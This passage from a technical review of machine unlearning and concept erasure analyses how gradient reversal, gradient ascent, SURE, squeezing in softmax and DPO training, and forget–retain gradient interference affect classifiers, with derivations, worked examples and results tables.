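One response was to replace the adversarial game with a problem that is easier to solve. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier for the unwanted attribute, removes the direction it uses from the feature vectors, and repeats. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) still uses an adversarial game but allows the features to change only through a linear projection. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula for the smallest change that leaves the features uncorrelated with the attribute, so that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. If the attribute is known for every example, the formula subtracts from each feature vector the value that a least-squares regression on the attribute predicts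 for it.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. The 2024 paper on projection methods says that linear projections seem to work well in practice even against nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute, and calls nonlinear removal largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, agree that existing methods remain vulnerable. Their own method removes the attribute gradually from finished features, so a user can see how much useful information is lost at each step. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead trains a network to reconstruct the original features from the attribute and a representation that has to be independent of it.

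Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared several removal methods on tabular data and chest X-rays and found that most well-known ones failed to remove demographic information. Successful removal also made the main prediction worse. On the Adult census data, the score for recovering the demographic attribute fell from 0.93 to 0.58, but the score for the main prediction fell from 0.89 to 0.79. They explain that some loss is unavoidable if the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, because features that carry no trace of the group must also lose some information about the outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction made from such features, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of the outcome. Parikh and colleagues suggest that adversarial methods may have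 looked beneficial in earlier studies because they did not fully remove demographic information.

Class unlearning is an extreme case of this correlation because every forget example has the same label. If a developer made the forget set indistinguishable from a mixture of all the other classes, the forgotten class's pictures would have to scatter among those classes. A reversal layer's effect in unlearning therefore depends heavily on what the forget set is compared with.

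### SURE: the forget set as a domain

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, bring the reversal layer to unlearning with a method called SURE. Their two domains are the forget set and a validation set of pictures that the original model never saw, drawn from the same distribution as the forget set. They start from the trained model and add a new two-layer domain classifier with random weights. The model then trains on the sum of two losses:

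- the ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set, which updates the feature extractor and the head;
- the domain loss on the forget and validation sets, which reaches the feature extractor through the reversal layer.

SURE never uses the class labels of the forget set. It trains the model to produce features for forget examples that look like those of pictures the model has not trained on, whereas gradient ascent makes the model wrong about them. SURE therefore has the same finite target as domain adaptation, a domain loss of log 2.

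In the main experiments, which used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Sepahvand and colleagues compared SURE with eight other methods and measured each one's distance from a retrained model. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone was too unstable to give good results, so they added a retain-set loss to it. They did the same for two methods that move the model's decision boundaries. The closest competitors were SCRUB, training with random labels, and L1Sparse, which trains on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each method and the retrained model, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the best epoch, and the second is the average over the five best epochs.

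| Data | SURE | L1Sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 2.15 | 1.50 / 1.33 | 7.82 / 6.37 |
| Forget set | 1.00 / 2.52 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.00 / 3.88 | 4.20 / 14.64 |
| Test set | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 1.48 | 1.26 / 1.02 | 0.40 / 0.88 |
| Test set, affected class | 0.84 / 2.41 | 2.04 / 2.53 | 1.68 / 2.24 | 2.34 / 3.34 |

SURE has the smallest gap in six of the eight comparisons. Some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs, and its gap on the forget set more than doubles when the average covers five epochs. SURE held up better than the other methods when Sepahvand and colleagues tuned them all for 500 forget examples and then ran them with 100 or 10.

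They also ran the kind of check that Elazar and Goldberg recommend. After unlearning ten pictures from one class, they trained a new nearest-neighbour classifier on the features to tell the unlearned pictures from test pictures. Its accuracy on SURE's features was closer to its accuracy on a retrained model's features than its accuracy on any other method's features was. This tests whether an attacker can detect that a picture was once in the training data, but not whether the features still show the picture's class.

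SURE's advantage over L1Sparse was less clear elsewhere. With a vision transformer, another type of image network, SURE did better in four of seven comparisons in the class setting and L1Sparse did better in three. Both methods also left the same 12.25% error on the forget set when the task was to repair damage from mislabelled pictures. SURE needs more updates than other methods, especially when the forget examples come from all classes. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest a separate domain classifier for each class as a possible solution, though this would mean training and storing more classifiers.

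SURE's design best suits a forget set that is only part of a class. A retrained model then treats the forgotten pictures like any new ones of that class, which is what the domain loss encourages. When the whole class must be forgotten, a validation set from the same distribution contains unseen pictures of that class. The original model recognises those too, so matching the forgotten pictures to them does not train the model to stop recognising the class. The retain-set loss has to do that, by lowering the forgotten class's logit on every retain example. SURE still came closest to the retrained model on accuracy in this setting, but the result cannot be credited to the reversal layer alone.

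The kind of forgetting depends on what the forgotten data is compared with. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses a reversal layer to make CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, forget the DomainNet image collection. Its domain classifier learns to tell DomainNet pictures from random noise, while an ordinary loss on other captioned pictures preserves the model's abilities. The domain loss again has a finite target, but reaching it would make CLIP's features for DomainNet pictures resemble its features for noise. A model retrained without DomainNet would probably still detect shapes and textures in those pictures, so reaching this target would remove much more than the influence of the data.

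## What happens to the logits when the model trains on a forgotten example?

Reversing the gradient of an output bias acts on the logits, whereas domain adaptation reverses a gradient to change the features. The softmax formula is enough to work out the effect on a single forget example. The derivations assume plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues note that in real training, the optimiser, the mix of examples in a batch and weight decay all change the exact path.

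### One step on the biases

In the four-class example, where the model should forget class 1, full gradient ascent and selective reversal lower the class 1 bias by the same amount but move the other three biases in opposite directions. The table also shows how one such step changes the probabilities when only the biases are trainable.

| Class | Probability before | Bias change, full ascent | Probability after | Bias change, selective reversal | Probability after |
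|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forgotten) | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.596 | −0.30 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.281 | −0.20 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.100 | −0.08 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.023 | −0.02 | 0.025 |

Full ascent lowers the forgotten class's probability by about ten percentage points, and selective reversal lowers it by about three. Selective reversal lowers all four logits, so the gaps between them change less. If the other three biases had stayed fixed, the same −0.30 change to the forgotten class's bias would have lowered its probability to 0.634. The ordinary steps on the retained biases therefore undo about half of the drop that the reversed bias would cause alone.

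For the general case, write p_f for the probability of the forgotten class and p_r for that of a retained class r. The gap b_f − b_r changes by

full ascent: −η[(1 − p_f) + p_r]

selective reversal: −η[(1 − p_f) − p_r]

The second bracket is the combined probability of every retained class except r, since 1 − p_f is the combined probability of all the retained classes. It can't be negative, so a selective step on the biases never raises the forgotten class's probability on that example. But the bracket is smallest when r is the class that the model most easily confuses with the forgotten one, so selective reversal is weakest against that class. Suppose the forgotten class is cat, and a classifier assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.29 for dog and 0.005 for each of two other classes. Full ascent lowers the cat bias by 0.59 relative to the dog bias, while selective reversal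 lowers it by 0.01.

### Two classes cancel exactly

With only two classes, 1 − p_f equals p_r, so the bracketed term is zero. Both biases fall by the same amount, so no probability changes for this image or any other. The next step is therefore the same size as the last, and the biases can keep falling at a constant rate.

A developer who tests the reversal on a yes-or-no classifier could easily mistake this for a bug. It happens only if the classifier has a separate logit for each answer. Many two-class models have a single logit and convert it into a probability with the logistic function. These models have one bias, and reversing its gradient does lower the forgotten class's probability.

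Between two classes and many, the strength of selective reversal depends on how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability. Let Q be the sum of the squared probabilities of the retained classes. For a small step, the logarithm of p_f changes by

full ascent: −η[(1 − p_f)² + Q]

selective reversal: −η[(1 − p_f)² − Q]

The effective number of alternatives can be measured by N = (1 − p_f)² / Q. N equals the number of retained classes when they are all equally likely, and it equals 1 when one of them holds all the remaining probability. Selective reversal has (N − 1)/(N + 1) times the effect of full ascent. In the four-class example, N is about 1.9, so selective reversal has 32% of the effect. With nine equally likely alternatives the figure is 80%, and with ninety-nine it is 98%. Having many classes is not enough to raise N, because an image that strongly resembles one retained class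 has an N close to 1 however many classes the head contains.

### Where the probability goes

Among the alternative classes, full ascent raises the logit of the most likely one the most, whereas selective reversal lowers it the most. After several steps, the two methods produce very different predictions. The table continues the four-class example, recalculating the gradient after every step, until the forgotten class's probability has fallen to about 0.08 under each method.

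| Method | Steps | Class 1 (forgotten) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full ascent | 4 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Selective reversal | 10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

After full ascent, the model classifies the picture as class 2 with fairly high confidence. After selective reversal, it spreads the probability over all three retained classes. If training continues, both tendencies get stronger. Full ascent raises each retained logit in proportion to its probability, so the most probable class increases its lead. Because selective reversal lowers each retained logit in proportion to its probability, that lead shrinks until the retained classes are equally probable.

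A retrained model has never seen a cat labelled as one, so it would probably tend to sort cats into the classes they resemble, with more confidence for some pictures than for others. If that is the standard, full ascent on the biases overshoots it, and selective reversal moves away from it.

When the model trains on a whole forget set, all the pictures share one set of biases. Each bias moves by the average of the changes the individual pictures would produce, so the levelling applies to the class as a whole, but a cat that looks a lot like a dog may still be classified as a dog.

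### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the concentration under full ascent the "squeezing effect". The paper analyses a softmax classifier with fixed features and trainable weight vectors. On the example being penalised, the logits change as in the bias calculation above, but with the learning rate multiplied by ‖φ‖², the squared length of the feature vector.

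They prove two results for a single step of any size. The penalised class always loses probability, and the likeliest of the other classes always gains. The reason is visible in the ratio of a class's new probability to its old one. If step changes are written Δz, the ratio for class i is

exp(Δz_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j)

The denominator is a weighted average of the same exponential over all classes. A class's probability rises if its own exponential is above this average and falls if it is below. The likeliest alternative becomes more probable because its logit increases the most, which puts its exponential above the average. The penalised class becomes less probable because its logit is the only one that falls.

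The probabilities of the classes in between can rise or fall. In the four-class example, full ascent first raises class 3's probability from 0.08 to 0.13 in three steps. By the fifth step, the probability has fallen to 0.06 even though class 3's logit has risen at every step, because class 2 has reached 0.91 and raised the average.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same work, explains this intuitively. A class becomes less probable when its own logit falls or when another logit rises and enlarges the softmax denominator. Raising the largest of the other logits enlarges the denominator most. Gradient ascent follows the steepest direction, so it lowers the forgotten class's logit and also raises the others, especially the largest.

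### Penalising a class that is already unlikely

The squeeze is worst when the penalised class has almost no probability left. Suppose a model gives the forgotten class 0.01 and the other three classes 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04. One step on the biases with a learning rate of 1 has these effects:

| Class | Before | After full ascent | After selective reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forgotten) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
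| 2 | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.072 |

Under full ascent, class 2 gains nine percentage points although the forgotten class had only one to give. Classes 3 and 4 supply the rest and lose almost half of their probability. For a small step, a retained class gains only if

p_r > Q − p_f(1 − p_f)

In the original example, where p_f is 0.70, the right-hand side is negative and every retained class gains. Here the right-hand side is about 0.65, so only class 2 gains.

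Successful unlearning produces this case. Once the forgotten class has become improbable, further ascent mostly shifts probability among the other classes. Selective reversal shifts it in the opposite direction, lowering the probability of class 2 by twelve points and making the model less confident in its prediction.

Cross-entropy contains a logarithm, which keeps its gradient large when the true class is improbable. If a method lowered the probability p_f directly, every logit change would have an extra factor of p_f and would shrink toward zero as p_f did. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of the formula with this extra factor in reinforcement learning. There, too, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most.

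### What experiments show about squeezing

Ren and Sutherland checked their analysis on a toy classifier with 50 classes, five random features and a single ascent step. When every class started with a probability near 0.02, the probability taken from the penalised class spread evenly over the others. They then penalised class 11, the most likely class, in a model that was confident about classes 5 to 11. The lost probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed. When they instead penalised class 42, which started at about 0.00001 in the same model, class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes.

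Their larger experiments concern language models, which use a softmax to choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains such a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the preferred response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, so half of its gradient is a form of ascent. Both responses usually come from other writers or models, and the model being trained often assigns them low probability.

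Researchers had already noticed that long DPO training makes even the preferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of response during training, including rephrasings and unrelated sentences, and found that all of them became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the likelihood of the token the model currently ranked first at every position in each preferred response. The total log-likelihood of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90.

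They also tested a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they trained the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalty would fall on responses the model considered likely. Other language models judged the results. Before DPO, the extra training made the answers slightly worse, with a win rate of 47% against the usual procedure. After four epochs of DPO, the win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

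*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) found the same overall pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Standard DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 11.9 and of rejected ones by 26.4, while raising that of the top choices by 5.9. The remedy worked less well in these experiments, where preferred responses still fell by 12.2, although unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

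Mouiche and Bahi's own method weakens the penalty on a rejected response once the model assigns it a low probability. With this change, preferred responses gained between 1.2 and 1.3, and unrelated ones lost less than 4. This fits the idea that penalising improbable outputs causes the damage, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because the change also prolongs the upward push on preferred responses.

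Adding ordinary training, which pushes upward as DPO does, would cancel the squeeze in unlearning if done on the same input. Suppose a model takes an ascent step on a picture with its true label f and an equally large descent step on the same picture with another label k. The terms in p cancel, so the logit of f falls by η, the logit of k rises by η, and no other logit changes. Most unlearning methods, however, take their descent steps on different pictures from the retain set, so the cancellation is only partial.

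Ren tested a similar mismatch with a model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. He trained it on random sequences, half with ascent and half with descent, at equal strength. The predictions became more peaked, whereas descent alone made them flatter. According to Ren, this happens because the upward pushes are spread over many different tokens, while the downward pushes all move probability to whichever token is already most likely.

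In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that squeezing explains as much as this suggests. They study GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a task, rewards the better ones and penalises the worse. They argue that in a model with two flawed actions and one good one, squeezing can temporarily make the less harmful flawed action more likely, but cannot raise its probability relative to that of the good action. They instead attribute persistent bad behaviour to similarity between examples, because an update on one example changes the predictions for similar ones.

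That argument relies on rewards that favour the good action. Full gradient ascent on a forget set has no such signal, since the loss treats all the other classes alike. The effect of similar examples does carry over to unlearning, but it works through the features, which the bias-only calculation leaves out.

### Adding the weight vectors

In the reversal stage of Zheng and colleagues' method, the weight vectors of the head train as well, and they follow the ordinary gradient. On a forget example, the ordinary step adds η(1 − p_f)φ to the forgotten class's weight vector. This raises the class's logit on that example by η(1 − p_f)‖φ‖². The reversed bias lowers the same logit by η(1 − p_f). Together they change it by

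η(1 − p_f)(‖φ‖² − 1)

The logit of the forgotten class therefore rises whenever ‖φ‖² is greater than 1. The 1 comes from the bias, which acts like the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. Reversing the sign of the bias gradient makes this feature's contribution to the logit change oppose that of the other features.

Networks usually exceed this limit. The feature vector of a ResNet-18 has 512 entries, so ‖φ‖² passes 1 once their root mean square is above 0.044. Changing the optimiser does not help much. Adam's first step moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so the quantity to compare with 1 becomes the sum of the absolute feature values, which is at least as large as ‖φ‖.

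The forgotten class's probability can rise even when its logit falls, because the retained logits are falling too. Each of them gets an ordinary step on both its weights and its bias and changes by −ηp_r(‖φ‖² + 1). For small steps, the probability of the forgotten class rises if

‖φ‖² > (N − 1)/(N + 1)

where N is again the effective number of alternatives. The limit in the four-class example is 0.32. With nine equally likely alternatives it is 0.8, and it never reaches 1. In a network that scales all its feature vectors to length 1, the forgotten logit stays where it is after one such step, and the class still becomes more probable.

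By this calculation, the reversal stage would usually make the model more confident that a forget example belongs to the forgotten class. Zheng and colleagues say instead that the stage weakens the model's decisions about that class. Their derivation considers the biases, where the forgotten class's value does fall relative to the others or at worst stays the same, but leaves out the weights' contribution to the logit.

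The next table compares four ways of taking the step, using the same starting probabilities, a learning rate of 1, and a feature vector with ‖φ‖² = 4.

| What is reversed | Change in class 1 logit | Class 1 (forgotten) after | Class 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary step) | +1.50 | 0.956 | 0.022 |
| Class 1 bias | +0.90 | 0.922 | 0.039 |
| Class 1 bias and weights | −1.50 | 0.518 | 0.244 |
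| Everything in the head (full ascent) | −1.50 | 0.186 | 0.646 |

With only the bias reversed, the result is close to ordinary training on the forgotten class, but a stronger reversal could change that. If the code multiplies the bias gradient by −c instead of −1, the forgotten logit changes by η(1 − p_f)(‖φ‖² − c), so in this example it falls only when c is above 4. The probability also falls when c is above about 6.6. The right value of c depends on the length of the feature vectors, which differs between networks and between pictures.

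Reversing the class's weights and bias together removes the conflict. The forgotten logit then changes by −η(1 − p_f)(‖φ‖² + 1) and each retained logit by −ηp_r(‖φ‖² + 1). These are the bias-only changes multiplied by ‖φ‖² + 1, so all the results from that calculation also hold for this example, including the levelling of the retained classes and the weakness against a close lookalike.

The two-class cancellation also occurs here. Both weight vectors change by the same vector and both biases by the same number, so the difference between the two logits stays the same for every input. If a developer reverses only the bias in a two-class model, the bias changes cancel, but the weight changes still train the model on the class it was supposed to forget, as in ordinary training.

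The weights also carry the update to other pictures. For a second picture x′, a step with only the bias reversed changes the forgotten logit by

η(1 − p_f)(φ(x)·φ(x′) − 1)

Pictures of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so the product φ(x)·φ(x′) is usually large for two forget examples. A training step on one cat picture then raises the cat logit on other cat pictures too. The logit falls only on pictures where the product is below 1, and those are more likely to be in the retain set.

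## What happens to the retained classes?

A gradient step on a forget example also changes the logits of images the model should still classify correctly. Training on the retain set helps protect those images, and it also lowers the forgotten class's bias without reversing any gradient signs.

### Retain data already lower the forgotten bias

The forgotten class f is never the true label on retain data, so every ordinary step lowers its bias by ηp_f, the learning rate times the predicted probability of f. The steps get smaller as f becomes less probable. If this bias is the only parameter that changes and η is 0.01, lowering p_f from 10% to 1% takes about 9,200 steps, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes another 90,000.

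The weights speed this up. The same step lowers the forgotten logit on that picture by ηp_f(‖φ‖² + 1), where the ‖φ‖² comes from the weights and the 1 from the bias. Measurements by Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the bias plays a small role. After they retrained a CIFAR-10 network without three classes, the average bias of those classes was only about 0.19 below the average of the others. When they instead fine-tuned the original network on the retain set, the gap was about 0.10. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero in both cases.

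Training on retain data does suppress the bias of an absent class, as Zheng and colleagues say, but a gap of 0.19 reduces the class's odds by only 17%. Retraining must therefore stop the predictions mainly through the weights and features. BiasShift, which changes only the bias, used a shift of 15.

### If the reversal stays on

Suppose the code also reverses the forgotten class's bias gradient on retain examples. The bias then rises by ηp_f. The retained biases still follow the ordinary gradient, and together they rise by the same total amount. With K classes, the forgotten bias therefore gains

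ηp_f(K − 2)/(K − 1)

on the average retained bias. With two classes the gain is zero, as in the earlier cancellation. With ten classes, it is 89% of the rise in the forgotten bias.

The higher bias raises p_f, which makes the next push larger. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the nine retained ones are equally common, and the model gives the forgotten class the same probability on every retain picture. If only the biases train, at a learning rate of 0.01, p_f takes about 10,400 steps to rise from 1% to 10% but only about 1,150 more to reach 50%. Zheng and colleagues raised a bias by hand and found that the model then labeled many other pictures as that class.

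A batch that mixes forget and retain examples is harder to diagnose. Reversal pushes the bias away from the point where the average predicted probability of the forgotten class equals its share of the examples. Ordinary training has already brought the bias close to that point, so it barely moves at first. But if the class makes up 10% of the data, the reversed gradient pushes its average predicted probability higher once it drifts up to 11%, or lower once it drifts down to 9%. Small random fluctuations can therefore determine whether the model stops predicting the class or predicts it for every input.

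Training the rest of the head does not remove this instability. Near a minimum, the gradient is approximately Hδ, where δ is the displacement from the minimum and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A step with selective reversal changes δ by −ηSHδ, where η is the learning rate and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each reversed parameter and 1 for the others. When H is positive definite, SH has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix H^½SH^½, which has as many negative eigenvalues as S has entries of −1. Reversing one bias therefore creates one direction in which displacements grow. A softmax head also has flat directions, because adding the same score to every class does not change the predicted probabilities. If those are the only flat directions and there are more than two classes, displacements still grow in one direction.

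The other parameters can slow the growth, though. The growth rate is at most η times the average of p_f(1 − p_f), which is small in a confident model. If that average is 0.002 and the learning rate is 0.01, a displacement takes at least 35,000 steps to double, so a developer could easily miss the growth in a short test.

The reversal must therefore depend on the example as well as the parameter. In PyTorch, the code can run the backward pass on the forget loss, reverse the bias gradient, and then run the backward pass on the retain loss, which adds its gradients to the stored ones. If the code adds the two losses before the backward pass, it can't reverse one loss's contribution to the bias gradient without reversing the other's. Running the forget and retain stages separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, also avoids the problem.

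When the reversal applies only to forget examples, both forget and retained examples push the forgotten class's bias down, so forgetting and retention are compatible for this parameter, at least when the model forgets a single class. The two goals conflict in the parameters that the classes share and in the retained classes' own biases and weights.

### Spill-over between pictures

A step on the head for picture x changes logit k on another picture x′ by

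−ηg_k[φ(x)·φ(x′) + 1]

where g_k is the gradient on logit k for picture x. The dot product measures how much the two pictures' features overlap. Reversing only the bias gradient of class k turns the +1 into −1.

In this example, the model must forget a picture of a cat, to which it assigns probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.08 for horse and 0.02 for lorry. It takes one step on the head with a learning rate of 1. The retained pictures start with these probabilities, in the same class order: 0.10, 0.85, 0.04 and 0.01 for the dog picture; 0.10, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.05 for the horse picture; and 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.95 for the lorry picture. The table shows the probability of the correct class for each retained picture.

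| Retained picture | φ(x)·φ(x′) | Before | Full ascent | Cat bias and weights reversed | Cat bias reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Horse | 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model's prediction for the lorry picture hardly changes under any method because the lorry's features do not overlap with the cat's. The prediction for the dog picture changes most, but full ascent makes the model more confident that it shows a dog. The same shift worsens the prediction for the horse picture, raising the probability the model assigns to "dog" from 0.25 to 0.35.

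Reversing the gradient sign for only the cat bias harms the classifier's prediction for the dog picture the most, because the weights still follow the ordinary gradient. The probability it assigns to "cat" for that picture rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Later training on dog pictures would have to correct this.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a related result for linear regression. They delete one example by gradient ascent and compare the model with one retrained without that example. The extra squared error on a retained example is proportional to the square of its dot product with the deleted one, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

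They also removed the digit 9 from a network trained on MNIST. Compared with retraining, both gradient ascent and random labels did more damage to the digits whose features were closest to those of the 9s. The one-step calculation does not predict this for full ascent, since the dog picture benefits. The difference probably arises because ascent on a whole network also changes the features, and because repeated steps favour one lookalike over the others.

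Fine-tuning on the retain set may hide some of the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyse a linear classifier trained on random labels for the forget set and true labels for the full retain set. As weight decay goes to zero, its predictions come to match the retrained model's on the retained training examples, but they can still differ on new examples that share features with the forget set. A developer who checks accuracy only on the retain set would miss these differences.

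One remedy is to replace the random labels on the forgotten pictures with predictions from a small network trained on the retained examples closest to the forget set. In tests that deleted part of a CIFAR-100 class, this brought the model much closer to one retrained without the deleted pictures, especially on pictures similar to them.

Language models have the same problem. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that, after unlearning, a model's answers drifted furthest from the original ones on retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set. It proposes training more often on those examples.

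### When forgetting and retaining interfere

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a more general formula that covers every parameter in the network. A small descent step on one example changes the loss on another by −η times the dot product of their gradients. Ascent on a forgotten example reverses the sign, so it raises the loss on a retained example when the two gradients point in similar directions.

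For the head alone, the dot product is

(Σ_k g_k g′_k)[φ(x)·φ(x′) + 1]

where g′_k is the gradient on logit k for x′. For the cat and dog pictures above, it is about −0.23, which is why full ascent on the cat helped the dog. Whole networks seem to behave differently. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports a positive dot product between the forget and retain gradients in every setting it measured, so ascent on the forget set works against the retain set.

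*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) attributes many of gradient ascent's failures to this interference. It argues that the forget and retain sets are usually statistically dependent, so a method cannot change the model's behaviour on one without affecting the other.

The clearest case is a forget set chosen at random. A model retrained without it should do about as well on the forgotten examples as on any new ones. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the probability of the two accuracies differing by at least ε is at most

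2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of forget examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. A method that drives forget accuracy far below test accuracy has therefore moved away from the retrained model.

They also study a logistic model with an exponential loss. Suppose it has a single weight w, and every forget and retain example carries the same evidence. With a weight penalty of λ = 0.01, training on either the full dataset or the retain set gives w = 3.39. If the model instead descends on the average retain loss and ascends on the average forget loss, the two gradients cancel exactly and the penalty pulls w to zero. This erases everything the model learned, although correct unlearning would have left w at 3.39.

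Fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards does not always repair the damage. In another small example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues remove two of four identical positive examples. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that remain, so the classifier's boundary moves as if all four were gone. The classifier then gets ten of the twelve retained examples right, while a retrained model gets eleven. Fine-tuning cannot get the model out of this worse local minimum.

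The main experiments used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the original model almost unchanged or badly damaged it. With a forget set of just ten random images, some gradient ascent runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. For another forget set, with 0.2% of the data, some runs that added gradient descent on the retain set also worked, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

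Forgetting a whole class avoids part of this problem. A model retrained without the class gets pictures of that class wrong, so the theorem about random forget sets doesn't apply. Retained classes can still share features with the forgotten one, so the risk is greatest when the classes look alike.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* asks how much weight the retain data need. It analyses a small convolutional network whose training pictures contain a useful pattern and random noise. The combined loss is

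αL_r − (1 − α)L_f

where L_r and L_f are the average losses on the two sets. Retain examples strengthen the useful pattern and forget examples weaken it, so their updates partly cancel. The paper's guarantees require α to be at least the retain set's share of the data. With a forget set of 5%, that means giving the retain loss a weight of at least 0.95.

The paper also compares ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In theory, SAM learns the retained pattern faster and can work with a smaller α. In the experiments, each model's score reflected how well it forgot and kept its accuracy, relative to a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, with forget sets of about 5%, SAM raised the average score of ascent plus descent from 81.8 to 83.5.

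Results varied widely around that average. The score rose from 83.7 to 94.2 for the pictures that the original network had memorised least, but fell from 83.3 to 75.1 for moderately memorised ones. Ordinary descent often reached lower accuracy on the forget set than SAM did, so some of SAM's advantage comes from protecting the retained data rather than from forgetting more.

### Adjusting conflicting gradients

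One response is to remove the part of the forget update that harms the retain set. *GDR-GMA*, a paper from 2024, borrows this idea from multi-task learning, where one network trains on several tasks at once. Let a be the ascent direction for the forget set and d the descent direction for the retain set. If their dot product is negative, the method replaces a with

a − [(a·d)/‖d‖²]d

For example, if a = (2, −1) and d = (0, 1), the second component of a would undo progress on the retain set. The formula removes that component and leaves (2, 0). To first order, the new step does not change the retain loss. The method projects d in the same way, so training on the retain set doesn't teach the model the forgotten examples again.

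The signs in the paper's formulas are confusing. The formulas define both vectors as ordinary loss gradients and apply the projection when their dot product is negative, but in that case gradient ascent on the forget set already lowers the retain loss. The method makes sense if the retain vector is the descent direction, as it is here.

Projection does not settle how large each update should be. When *GDR-GMA* tested fixed weights without projection, giving the forget gradient a weight of 0.3 or less left both losses almost unchanged, while 0.4 or more raised both. The method therefore adjusts the weight λ during training:

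λ = 1 / (1 + exp[100(Δ − 0.02)])

Δ is the absolute difference between the current retain loss and its original value. The update is η[λa + (1 − λ)d]. λ starts at 0.88, falls to 0.50 when the retain loss has risen by 0.02, and reaches 0.05 when the loss has risen by 0.05. This drop in λ acts as a brake, which plain gradient ascent lacks.

*GDR-GMA* measures success by the average gap from a retrained model across four scores: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and unseen pictures, and the result of a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. For forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with a ResNet-18, the results were:

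| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Average gap | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0 | 33.20 |
| Ascent plus descent | 19.36% | 97.66% | 10.30 | 0.71 |
| *GDR-GMA* | 0.00% | 96.26% | 2.29 | 0.75 |

The method forgot the class completely, but its accuracy on the retain set was lower than with plain ascent plus descent. When the task was to forget a random fifth of the data, ascent plus descent had a gap of 16.91, compared with 4.89 for the method without projections and 2.04 for the full method. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the changing weight rather than the projection.

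The full method must also check whether a retain step would reteach forget examples outside the current batch. Recomputing all the gradients for this check took 102 minutes in the random-data test. Reusing the gradients from the previous epoch reduced this to 1.4 minutes, with almost the same average gap.

In 2025, Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, proposed a way to encourage agreement without an explicit projection. They define the forget loss L_f as the negative of cross-entropy, so that minimising it produces ascent. At each step, they first take a trial step on the retain loss:

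θ′ = θ − α∇L_r(θ)

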